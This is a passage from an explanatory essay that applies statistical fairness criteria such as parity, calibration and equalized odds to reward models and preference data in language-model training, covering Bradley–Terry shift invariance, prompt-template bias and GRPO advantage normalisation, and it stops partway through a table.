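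Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold can be wrong when the value of one choice depends on the others. For example, all students may benefit from a diverse student body. Training data is similar, since a language model won't learn to write poems from mathematics answers alone. A developer may therefore have good reason to reserve 450 places for poems, but they can do that with an explicit quota, without changing the scores.

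### Which criteria fairness can require

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden looked for fairness criteria that a perfectly fair predictor could violate. Hedden imagined people divided between two rooms, where each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that chance as its score and predicts heads when it is above 50 percent. It ignores which room the person is in and has the best evidence available, so it's hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone.

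The table uses illustrative numbers and assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as expected.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of heads | 60% for 15 people, 20% for 5 | 90% for 10 people, 10% for 10 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Coins landing tails with a prediction of heads | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that come true | 9 of 15 | 9 of 10 |

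The predictions violate demographic parity and equalized odds even though the base rates are equal. The scores are still calibrated, because a coin scored at 60 percent has a 60 percent chance of heads in either room. Hedden concludes that, of the main statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, also argues for a single formal criterion of procedural fairness, but chooses equal predictive values. For yes-or-no predictions, positive predictions must come true equally often in each group, and likewise for negative ones. The coins are a counterexample to this criterion, since predictions of heads come true 60 percent of the time in one room and 90 percent in the other.

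*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects to the common claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for different groups, because people belong to many groups at once. A reward model could likewise be calibrated between mathematics and poetry while over-scoring sonnets and under-scoring limericks.

### Why the criteria conflict

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developers replied that its predictive values were equal across race. In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova published a result that explains why both claims can be true.

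Let p be the base rate, t the share of good answers that a filter keeps, and v the share of kept answers that are good. The share of bad answers that the filter keeps is then

f = t · p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v.

Suppose a filter keeps 80 percent of the good answers in both mathematics and poetry, and 80 percent of the answers it keeps in each category are good. Out of 600 good and 400 bad mathematics answers, it keeps 480 good ones and 120 bad ones, which is 30 percent of the bad answers. Out of 300 good and 700 bad poems, it keeps 240 good ones and 60 bad ones, which is 8.6 percent of the bad poems. If the share of good answers differs between categories and the filter makes mistakes, these three rates cannot all be equal across categories.

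Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They asked when scores can be calibrated in each group and also have the same average in both groups among good cases and among bad cases. Call these averages x and y. The average of calibrated scores in a category equals its base rate, so

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6 for mathematics, and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3 for poetry.

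Unless the base rates are equal, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, analyse the conflict that matters most for reward parity. Under equalized odds, t and f are the same in both categories, and the filter keeps a share pt + (1 − p)f of each. The difference between the two shares is

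(p₁ − p₂)(t − f).

It is zero only if the base rates are equal or the filter does no better than chance, keeping good and bad answers at the same rate.

In the paper's mortgage example, 33 percent of experienced workers and 10 percent of young workers repay on time. A bank can preselect 30 percent of each group, including 70 percent of the reliable payers in each. But it then preselects 10 percent of the unreliable payers among experienced workers and 26 percent among young workers.

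The formula implies that a shrinking gap between categories can mean a reward model is getting worse, which is a problem for anyone who uses the gap to measure unfairness. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, a poor filter with t = 0.6 and f = 0.4 produces a gap of 6 percentage points, a good filter with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 produces a gap of 24 points, and a perfect filter produces a gap of 30.

### Replies in defence of parity

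In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) re-examines the objections to parity from Dwork, Hardt and their colleagues, finds them "rather weak", and argues that parity plays a distinctive role in judging fairness. According to *Fair Models in Credit* (2023), Räz calls parity "non-conservative" because even a perfect classifier generally fails it and meeting it forces a change in the status quo. Hardt and colleagues object to this, but someone who thinks the status quo is unjust could see it as an advantage. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) cites Räz for the view that parity may help reduce historical inequalities, but warns that parity ignores which students are likely to drop out.

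Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, answer the examples of careless or malicious selection by pointing out that no single criterion can prevent every abuse. That seems right, since the examples show that parity isn't enough for fairness, but not that it is harmful. The argument about perfect prediction is more serious, and Foulds and Pan largely agree with the critics on it. They advise against parity when the groups differ for legitimate reasons.

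They also recommend partial parity, for example by narrowing the gap as far as possible while keeping at least 95 percent of the original accuracy. In the pool of 2,000 answers, a perfect reward model could make up to 100 mistakes. The developer could drop 50 good mathematics answers and keep 50 bad poems, which narrows the gap in selection rates from 30 points to 20. Closing the gap completely would require 300 mistakes.

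Critics of parity also rely on recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. A reward model that perfectly predicts human labels, for example, also reproduces any errors in them. Hardt and colleagues themselves warn that the measured outcome may be unreliable or biased, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends parity in that situation.

Sometimes no outcome is recorded, as is usually the case when a developer compares a poem with a proof. Bargh and colleagues note that Dutch researchers and institutions often check for parity because it doesn't require knowing who was really eligible or guilty. But they warn that parity can hide unequal error rates and that error rates can be equal without parity, so they advise looking for differences in base rates first.

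When nobody knows whether a gap is legitimate, Foulds and Pan would put the burden of proof on those who want to keep it. They assume that wrongly removing a gap and wrongly keeping it do equal damage to merit-based selection. Wrongly removing it harms the advantaged group, which can better bear the harm, so they favour parity when the gap is as likely to be legitimate as not.

### Objections that apply to answers as well as people

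Much of this dispute depends on people having moral claims. For Hinsch, individuals are the primary source of such claims, and groups have them only through their members. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, reserves "discrimination" for treatment that systematically disadvantages a social group. According to the chapter, an employer who rejects all left-handed applicants may be acting arbitrarily rather than discriminating, unless left-handed people lose opportunities across society.

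A low score doesn't deprive a poem or a short answer of opportunities or do it an injustice, so the arguments for parity based on equality and historical injustice don't apply to task categories or response lengths. Legal arguments don't apply either, including those based on the American guideline that treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact in employment. The argument from diversity does apply, as a reason to include many kinds of tasks in the training data.

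The argument about the burden of proof is also unpersuasive for task categories. In the earlier pool, equalising raised quality if the gap was bias and lowered it by slightly more if the gap was real, so if both are equally likely, the expected effect is close to zero. When the groups are people, Foulds and Pan can decide by asking who can better bear a mistake, but mathematics and poetry don't differ in that way.

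Some objections to parity also concern only people. The firm that selects unqualified candidates to discredit a minority does wrong because it harms people's prospects. Hedden's question about what fairness requires doesn't arise for poems either. Calibration is still useful to a developer, though, because pooled selection works best when equal scores indicate equal quality.

The objections of Hardt and colleagues and of Corbett-Davies and Goel apply here almost unchanged because they rest on arithmetic. If categories differ in quality, equal quotas can replace good answers with bad ones, whether or not anyone has a claim to equal treatment. The same is true of length wherever longer answers really are better. But these objections justify keeping only the part of a gap that is signal, and the example of the perfect reward model assumes the whole gap is signal.

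A task category can also correspond to a group of people. If a chatbot answers medical questions worse in one language than in another, speakers of the first language have a legitimate complaint about the answers. But raising the scores to match those in the other language would leave the answers just as bad and make the problem harder for the developer to see.

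## The case for asking how the difference arose

Critics of parity are right when a gap reflects a real difference, but its defenders are right when the measurement created the gap. Several researchers therefore argue that deciding whether to equalise a gap requires first taking a position on where it came from.

### Quality, observation and decision

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish three spaces that people often conflate when discussing fairness. The construct space holds the qualities a decision-maker would like to use, such as a college applicant's intelligence or perseverance. The observed space holds what the decision-maker can measure, such as an IQ score or answers to a survey about perseverance. The decision space holds the outcomes, such as admission or rejection. A college sees only the measurements, so it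 has to assume something about how they relate to the qualities.

One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning the measurements reflect the qualities with only a small error. Another is "we're all equal", meaning all groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities, so any sizeable gap in scores between groups must come from the measurement. Friedler and colleagues cite research on the SAT, an American admissions test, whose verbal questions worked differently for African-American students. That casts doubt on the scores as a measure of those students' ability.

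The two assumptions call for different treatment. If the scores are accurate, a college can treat similar applicants alike by giving similar scores the same treatment, and forcing equal outcomes on the groups would be unfair. If the groups are equal, equal outcomes guarantee that the process does not introduce a difference between them, however distorted their scores are.

"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups may differ, but the college should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from circumstances outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of their schools. Friedler and colleagues use one assumption for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

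### The same stages for a reward model

For a reward model, the construct is the true quality of an answer and the observation is a human rating. The reward model adds another stage because it learns to imitate the ratings and may distort them further. A gap between categories can arise at any of these stages.

| Stage | Example of how a gap can arise |
|---|---|
| True quality | The language model translates badly |
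| Human rating | Raters of translations deduct more points for an equally serious fault |
| Model score | Training leaves the levels of different prompts undetermined |
| Selection | A single cut-off turns a small gap in scores into a large gap in selection rates |

Suppose raters grade each answer from 1 to 10, and essays average 7 while translations average 5. The gap might arise because professional translators grade the translations and deduct 2 points more than the essay raters would for comparable faults. In that case, the developer should add 2 points to every translation. Or one panel might grade everything by the same standard, and the translations average 5 because the language model leaves out sentences. Adding 2 points would then give faulty translations the same scores as decent essays. To tell the two cases apart, the developer could ask one panel to regrade a sample from each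 category.

A rater's uniform harshness toward one task category affects only ratings of single answers. A rater who takes 2 points off every translation still prefers the same translation in any pair, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on those choices never learns the harshness. If the model gives translations low scores, something else is the cause. Comparisons can still teach the model other rater faults, such as a preference for long answers over good ones.

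Developers also have an advantage over admissions officers, because in some categories they can run a program or check a proof instead of taking either assumption on trust.

### When parity follows

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, use this scheme to derive the rule that one should enforce parity if and only if the measurement is biased between the groups and the groups are truly equal in the construct.

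The rule applies only if the measurement is biased and the groups don't actually differ. Without measurement bias there is nothing to correct, and because parity removes the whole observed gap, it also removes any real difference between the groups.

A gap that is part signal and part bias is again hard to handle. Friedler and colleagues point out that when a measurement exaggerates a real difference, equalising outcomes discriminates against the better group, and leaving the scores alone discriminates against the other. The rule counts against parity here but gives no alternative.

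In *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) define disparity amplification as a gap in a model's outputs that exceeds the gap in the construct. A filter that keeps or discards answers amplifies disparity if its selection rates differ by more than the shares of truly good answers do. In the earlier pool, 60 percent of the mathematics answers and 30 percent of the poems were good, so the selection rates may differ by up to 30 percentage points without amplifying the disparity.

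Demographic parity always prevents amplification, but it limits accuracy unless the groups are equal. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model satisfying parity can have an accuracy of at most 1 − d/2, averaged over the two groups, where d is the true gap between them. For the mathematics answers and poems this limit is 0.85, which matches the 300 mistakes in 2,000 that full parity required. Equalized odds also prevents amplification if the observed labels are accurate, and it still permits a perfect model. But if the labels are biased, a model can satisfy equalized odds and reproduce the bias.

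When a gap is partly real and partly bias, Yeom and Tschantz assume that a fraction α of the gap in the observed labels is real, and they limit the output gap to α times the observed gap. This α plays the same role as the fraction s in the earlier pool. Suppose raters approve 60 percent of the mathematics answers but only 20 percent of the poems, and three quarters of that gap is real. Selection rates may then differ by up to 0.75 × 40 = 30 points. A developer who wrongly sets α to 0.5 can reach an accuracy of at most 0.95, and one who sets it too high may allow amplification. Developers have to estimate α from evidence about the raters or the answers, because the formula takes it as an input.

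Yeom and Tschantz also argue that calibration, the criterion Hedden defends, does not prevent amplification. Suppose half the poems and half the mathematics answers are good. A reward model scores every poem 0.50. It scores 98 percent of the mathematics answers 0.51 and the remaining 2 percent, all bad, 0. These scores are calibrated, since 51 percent of the mathematics answers scored 0.51 are good. But a cut-off between 0.50 and 0.51 keeps 98 percent of the mathematics answers and no poems.

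Amplification would be a serious objection if the two categories were groups of job applicants. Between task categories, it is mainly a problem of coverage. A developer loses poems from the training data, but the average quality of the kept answers is no lower, because the poems would have been good only 50 percent of the time. Yeom and Tschantz treat amplification as a reason to investigate a model rather than something to remove through training, since correcting only the output would leave the cause in place.

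### Unjust causes

Hertweck and colleagues think the distilled rule leaves out the moral question of why groups differ in the construct. They add an earlier stage, innate potential, and use the term "life's bias" for the influences that lead people with equal potential to develop different abilities.

In an example from the computer scientist Reuben Binns, women have worse credit histories than men. Lenders may have been more lenient when men paid late, which is measurement bias. Or women may find repayment harder because they are more often single parents, which is life's bias. In the second case the difference in repayment is real, so the original rule would not call for parity. But women aren't responsible for either cause. If that is the reason for correcting the first, it seems to be a reason for correcting the second too.

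Not all of life's bias is unjust. Some philosophers hold that parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the children gain an advantage. The extended rule is therefore to enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and either the measurement is biased or unjust causes made their abilities differ.

Hertweck and colleagues then reject this rule with two counterexamples. In the first, every fetus would have the same risk of a painful, life-shortening disorder if not for pollution, which raises the risk in one group. Mothers in that group live near chemical factories because discrimination has kept them poor. A therapy before birth cures the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. The groups have equal potential and the cause of the difference is unjust, so the rule requires equal treatment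 rates. But any departure from the test's results leaves at least one person worse off and nobody better off, because it either denies the therapy to someone who needs it or gives it to someone who gets only the migraines.

In the second counterexample, drones rescue people from a flood. A system that maximises the number of lives saved sends them mostly to the crowded city, so people in the suburbs are perhaps ten times less likely to be rescued. One group lives mostly in the city and the other mostly in the suburbs, only because people mildly prefer neighbours from their own group. Although there is no measurement bias or injustice, Hertweck and colleagues think that fairness calls for more equal chances, because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody deserves to drown for living in a suburb.

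The first counterexample is stronger, as Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who believes rescuers should save as many people as possible will reject the second, and Hertweck and colleagues would themselves balance parity against the number of lives saved. They conclude that the cause of a difference can't settle the matter alone, and that decision-makers should also ask how their decisions benefit or harm the people affected.

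Like the earlier arguments from historical injustice, the extended rule and the second reading of "we're all equal" apply only to people. A bad upbringing can keep a person from fulfilling their innate potential, but a 50-word answer has no upbringing or innate potential. For lengths and most task categories, we are left with only the original questions of whether the ratings are biased and whether the answers are equally good.

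### Which constraint recovers from biased labels

If the ratings are biased but the categories are equally good, a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove this for a simplified setting with two groups. They assume that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and makes evenly spread errors at the same rate η in both. In the simplest form of bias, each truly good member of the disadvantaged group receives the label "bad" with probability ν.

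In a hypothetical set of 1,000 mathematics answers and 1,000 poems, the best classifier accepts 500 of each and is wrong on 10 percent of them, so η = 0.1. Raters label the mathematics correctly but call 60 percent of the good poems bad, so ν = 0.6.

| | Mathematics | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts, raters say good | 450 | 180 |
| Classifier accepts, raters say bad | 50 | 320 |
| Classifier rejects, raters say good | 50 | 20 |
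| Classifier rejects, raters say bad | 450 | 480 |

Ordinary training looks for the classifier that disagrees least with the labels. That classifier would reject every poem, because rejecting the 500 poems that the best classifier accepts reduces the disagreements on those poems from 320 to 180.

Equal opportunity prevents this by requiring the classifier to accept the same share of the answers labelled good in each category. The best classifier meets this requirement because it accepts 90 percent of them in both, 450 of 500 in mathematics and 180 of 200 in poetry. A classifier that rejected all the poems would also have to reject all the mathematics answers. That would remove 140 disagreements in poetry but add 400 in mathematics, so training under the constraint returns the best classifier.

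For mislabelling alone, this works whenever

1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η),

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population. In the example, 0.8 exceeds 0.54. Blum and Stangl's full theorem also covers training data from which some good or bad examples in the disadvantaged group are missing. If that group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier however strong these biases are, as long as they leave some correctly labelled good examples and some bad ones.

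Equalized odds rules out the best classifier here because the constraint also requires equal acceptance rates across categories for answers labelled bad. The best classifier accepts 50 of 500 such answers in mathematics (10 percent) and 320 of 800 in poetry (40 percent).

Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their worked example concerns missing data. If half the good poems never reach the training set, a perfect classifier accepts one third of the remaining poems instead of one half, which violates parity. Mislabelling removes no poems, so the best classifier still accepts 500 from each category. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive exact conditions for parity, and for mislabelling alone these reduce to the same inequality as for equal opportunity. Parity can therefore correct for harsh raters when the categories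 really are equal, as the distilled rule would suggest. Their conditions for missing data conflict with Blum and Stangl's example, apparently because the proof uses each group's original make-up instead of what is left in the training set.

A developer who is unsure whether the categories are equal is safer choosing equal opportunity, because a perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the base rates are, even when the labels are biased.

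Another of Blum and Stangl's examples shows that equal shares of "good" labels can also hide bias. Suppose a quarter of 1,200 poems are good. Raters mislabel half of the 300 good poems as bad, and two thirds of the 900 bad ones never reach the training set. Of the 600 poems left, 150 are labeled "good", so the share is still a quarter even though half the good poems are mislabeled.

All these results assume that raters' mistakes fall on good poems at random. If raters reject only the good poems that don't rhyme, the labels also give the classifier wrong information about which poems are good. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about an American healthcare algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because less money had historically gone to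 black patients than to white patients with the same needs. Equalising the groups' rates would not be enough to correct this, since the change also has to reach the right patients.

### Gaps that vanish when something else is held fixed

A gap may also arise because the groups differ in some other respect. Conditional parity requires outcomes to be independent of the group among cases that match on a chosen set of variables. Favier and colleagues place it between ordinary demographic parity, where the set is empty, and the case where the set includes every available variable, so that group membership must make no difference between people who are otherwise alike.

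The classic example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, which Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell analysed in 1975. These are the figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Men: applicants | Men: admitted | Women: applicants | Women: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
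| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Overall, men were far more likely to be admitted. But women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, and the differences in the other two were small. About half the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but 7 percent of the women did. If men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions, and the admission rates had stayed the same, 39 percent of the men and 43 percent of the women would have gotten in.

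Whether this clears the university depends on whether it is legitimate to hold department fixed. That is reasonable when judging the admissions committees, which could only choose among the people who applied. But Bickel and colleagues suggested that upbringing and schooling had steered women toward crowded fields with less funding. Anyone who considers that steering unjust, or thinks the university should have created more places in those fields, will not accept that the choice of department justifies the gap.

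With rewards, too, either choice can be right. Suppose 80 percent of coding prompts are hard but only 20 percent of translation prompts are. In both categories, 80 percent of the answers to easy prompts and 30 percent of the answers to hard prompts are good. Overall, 40 percent of the coding answers and 70 percent of the translations are good, but there is no gap between prompts of equal difficulty. A developer who wants to know whether a language model is weaker at coding should therefore hold difficulty fixed. When selecting training data, however, the developer should treat the 30-point gap as signal, because a broken program is a bad example however hard the task was.

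A reward gap between task categories can be bias even if it disappears when another variable is held fixed. If essays outscore summaries only because they are longer and the reward model overrates length, the gap disappears among answers of equal length, even though it never reflected quality. Holding a variable fixed can show how a gap arises, but someone still has to judge whether that variable should affect the score. Test designers face the same choice when they match test-takers on ability before comparing groups, as do researchers deciding what to keep the same when they rewrite a text to change one attribute.

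## The case that only comparisons within a prompt count

A Bradley–Terry reward model is trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a gap in reward level between two categories may be an accident, unrelated to quality or bias. On this view, a developer should use the scores only to compare answers to the same prompt, and has no reason to defend or remove the gap. Defenders and critics of parity, by contrast, both assume that the gap has something to do with quality or bias.

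### What preference data leaves open

Take any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt, and define new scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For every labelled pair,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The Bradley–Terry probability of a label depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to both scores doesn't change it. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities, so it doesn't change either. A developer could add 100 to every coding score and fit the human labels exactly as well as before.

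The converse also holds. If two sets of scores give the same probability for every pair of answers to a prompt, they must have the same differences, because σ is strictly increasing, so they can differ only by one constant for that prompt. Preference data therefore determines the margins between answers to a prompt but not the prompt's overall level. If 88 percent of annotators prefer one answer to another, its score should be about 2 higher, and a margin of 1 or 4 would fit the data worse.

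A trained network still gives every prompt some overall reward level, which depends on the network's starting weights and how it generalises across prompts. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention that this affects ensembles, in which developers combine several reward models to catch errors. Two models can agree on every comparison and still score the same answer 3 and −5, so the spread of scores across models is a poor measure of their uncertainty.

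Reward levels may still be informative. A feature that separates good answers from bad ones within a prompt, such as a correct calculation, may also be more common in the answers to some prompts than to others. But if levels do track quality, it is because of how the network generalises, and a developer has to check that they do.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A short derivation shows why the ideal solution under a KL penalty ignores levels too. For one prompt, the aim is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

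J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Let Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes these probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Putting this expression for r(y) into J makes π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

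Adding a constant c to every score for the prompt multiplies both exp(r(y)/β) and Z by exp(c/β). The two factors cancel, so π* stays the same. Multiplying every score by a positive number a turns exp(r(y)/β) into exp(a · r(y)/β), which leaves no common factor to cancel, so π* generally changes.

Level parity therefore doesn't change the optimal policy, but spread parity does. Suppose 98 percent of annotators prefer one of two programs, a reward lead of 4, and 73 percent prefer one of two poems, a lead of 1. With β = 1 and equal starting chances, the optimal policy chooses the preferred program 98 percent of the time and the preferred poem 73 percent of the time, whatever the levels. If the developer sets both leads to 2.5, both figures become 92 percent. The policy then chooses the preferred program less often than the annotators do, and the preferred poem much more often.

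A real network cannot set the probabilities for each prompt separately, but the result for shifts still holds. Adding c(x) raises the average of J over all prompts by the average of c(x), which doesn't depend on the network. A change of scale matters even more for a real network, because improving on one prompt can make it worse on another, and prompts with a wide spread of rewards have more influence on that tradeoff.

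DPO depends on the same cancellation. *BA-DPO* (2026) explains that the term with Z drops out when the rearranged reward is put into the Bradley–Terry formula. The implicit reward that remains has a level, but that level doesn't measure quality. Averaged over the starting model's answers, the implicit reward equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), so a low average in a category means that training moved the model a long way there.

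### Where a shift still matters

The absolute level of reward scores matters again when a developer compares them across prompts. The clearest example is pooled selection, which applies one cut-off to responses from many prompts. Adding a constant to one prompt's scores can then move all its responses across the cut-off.

Fixed thresholds can make reward levels matter again in reinforcement learning. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rewards a language model's reasoning by the average probability that the model then gives to the words of a reference answer. Some reference answers are easy to guess, so the method subtracts the probability that the model gives without reasoning, and then limits the result to between 0 and 1. The subtraction alone would shift every reward for a prompt by the same amount. With the limit, reasoning that lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.5 and reasoning that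 lowers it to 0.1 both earn 0, so training can't distinguish them.

Some algorithms normalise rewards over a batch of prompts. Suppose a batch contains two answers to a coding prompt, scored 5 and 3, and two answers to a poetry prompt, scored −3 and −5. The standard deviation is 4.1, so dividing by it shrinks the 2-point difference within each prompt to 0.49. If the developer first subtracts each prompt's mean, the scores become 1 and −1 for both prompts, the standard deviation is 1, and the difference stays at 2. Without that step, the gap between the categories' average scores reduces the learning signal to about a quarter. If the KL penalty is fixed, this is like making its coefficient β four times as large.

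The overall level of a prompt's scores also adds noise, because training estimates its updates from a few sampled answers. The simplest method multiplies each sampled answer's score by the change that would make that answer more likely. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely answers scored 1 and 0, and training adjusts the log-odds of the first. The estimated update is 0.5 or 0, depending on which answer the model writes, and averages 0.25. Adding 10 to both scores changes the estimate to 5.5 or −5. The average is still 0.25, but the typical error is 21 times as large.

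Developers reduce this noise by subtracting an estimate of the prompt's reward level, which often comes from a second network called a value network. If that network predicts the level badly, the noise remains. This remaining noise is a good practical reason to center rewards in reinforcement learning, and it doesn't depend on whether categories are equally good.

### When the shift attaches to a format

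Wang and colleagues argue that a shift is often more harmful than the algebra suggests. A reward model processes the prompt and the answer as one text, so it can attach the shift to features of the answer. If every training answer to a request for an academic paper is an academic paper, the comparisons cannot separate a bonus for the prompt from a bonus for the format. Wang and colleagues call the result prompt-template bias.

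The bias is harmless as long as every answer has the requested format. But during reinforcement learning, the language model may respond to a request for a brief with an academic paper on the right topic. If papers get a bonus of 3 and briefs get none, a paper that is 1 point worse than the brief scores 2 points higher. The reward difference within the prompt is then wrong, so even the optimal policy will write papers when users ask for briefs.

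In one example, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technology article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15. After correction the scores were −5.76 and −4.19, so the advertisement came first. The bonus doesn't always decide the ranking, though. When a prompt asked for a journal entry about the stars, the same ordinary model ranked the technology article last of five formats.

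The correction adds a second output, C(x), which predicts a prompt's average score from the prompt alone. Training adds the following term to the Bradley–Terry loss, with a weight of 0.05:

(r(x, y₁) − C(x))² + (r(x, y₂) − C(x))².

Reinforcement learning then uses r(x, y) − C(x) as the reward.

Subtracting C(x) cannot remove a format bonus, because C(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt and subtracting it leaves their order unchanged. Any change in order must come from the extra training term. For a single pair, the best C(x) is midway between the two scores, and the term then equals half the squared margin, so it works partly as a limit on margins. Even when all annotators agree on a pair, training stops at a margin of about 2.1. This may shrink format bonuses, but it also shrinks real differences between answers to the same prompt.

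Wang and colleagues trained on Llama 2 7B and got mixed results. The correction raised the reward model's accuracy from 52.2 to 55.4 percent on reasoning pairs and from 31.3 to 34.4 percent on safety pairs, but lowered it from 89.7 to 74.0 percent on ordinary chat. A language model trained with the corrected rewards gained 2.1 points on DROP, a reading test, while its MT-Bench score fell from 3.09 to 2.98. A version that also corrects for length reached 3.67 on MT-Bench. None of these tests measures whether answers have the requested format, which was the original problem.

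Wang and colleagues also assume that categories will have similar average scores once the bias is gone. This assumption is harmless in reinforcement learning but not in pooled selection.

A more direct remedy would be to collect comparisons in which one answer has the wrong format. The reward model could then learn from ordinary preference data how well each format suits a given prompt.

### Data that fixes the level

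Developers who need scores that are comparable across prompts can ask annotators to compare answers to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model allows this. The probability of preferring y₁ as an answer to x₁ over y₂ as an answer to x₂ is σ(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)). Adding a prompt-dependent shift c(x) to the scores changes this difference by c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the labels now constrain the shift. If 73 percent of annotators prefer a program to a poem, the program should score 1 point higher. Once such comparisons link all the prompts, directly or through other prompts, the scores are determined up to a single constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect pooled selection.

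Sun and colleagues also prove that comparisons across prompts can produce more accurate labels. In their model, an annotator picks the better answer with probability σ(kΔ), where Δ is the difference in quality and k is the annotator's ability. If the quality of answers to one prompt varies normally with standard deviation 1 and k is 1, annotators label 67.5 percent of pairs correctly. If the prompts' average quality varies just as much, drawing the two answers from different prompts doubles the variance of Δ, and accuracy rises to 72.5 percent.

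The gain comes from pairs in which one prompt has better answers than the other, so it may not help a reward model choose among answers to the same prompt. The proof assumes that annotators can compare a poem with a mathematical proof as reliably as they compare two poems when the difference in quality is the same. It also assumes that every answer has a true value on one common scale, which someone who trusts only within-prompt comparisons would deny. A developer can partly avoid that dispute by asking a narrower question, such as which of two answers would be more useful as training data.

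Another method in the same paper trains a classifier to predict, for each answer separately, whether it won its comparison. If every prompt supplies one winner and one loser, half the answers to each prompt are winners, so an accurate classifier gives every prompt the same average probability. In that case the method imposes a form of level parity without evidence for it, even though it appears to give absolute scores.

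Comparing across prompts also lets annotators' tastes affect the scores. *BA-DPO* describes a 2024 model by Ferrara and colleagues in which evaluator k perceives an item in group g with true score s as having score s + θₖδ_g, where θₖ is the evaluator's bias and δ_g sets how it applies to the group. The bias cancels when both items belong to the same group. Comparisons across groups can show which raters are more biased than others but can't reveal a bias that all raters share, because adding a constant a to every θₖ and subtracting a · δ_g from every true score leaves all the probabilities the same.

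Ratings of single answers also determine the reward level for each prompt. If a reward model already predicts the average rating of each answer, adding the same offset c(x) to every answer increases its average squared error on that prompt by c(x)², so training settles on c(x) = 0. The scores then also reflect raters' harshness toward a category. A developer could reduce the amount of rating needed by using comparisons to learn the differences between answers to the same prompt, and a small number of ratings from each category to set the levels.

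### Normalising each prompt in training

Many developers now train language models with automatic checks instead of a reward model, for example by testing whether a program runs correctly. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The language model writes a group of answers to a prompt, and each answer gets an advantage,

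Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. GRPO thus gives every prompt the same level and the same spread, unless all its rewards are equal. Under this algorithm, a gap in average reward between categories cannot favour either one.

If one answer in eight is correct and correct answers earn 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 = 2.65. If four are correct, each gets 1.0. (Some versions of the algorithm use a slightly larger standard deviation, which gives 2.47 and 0.94.)

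Zichen Liu and colleagues objected to dividing by the standard deviation in 2025 and proposed Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean. According to *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026), the objection is that the division inflates advantages on prompts the model almost always or almost never solves, at the expense of prompts of medium difficulty, which may be more informative.

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong | Dr. GRPO: correct | Dr. GRPO: wrong |
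|---|---|---|---|---|
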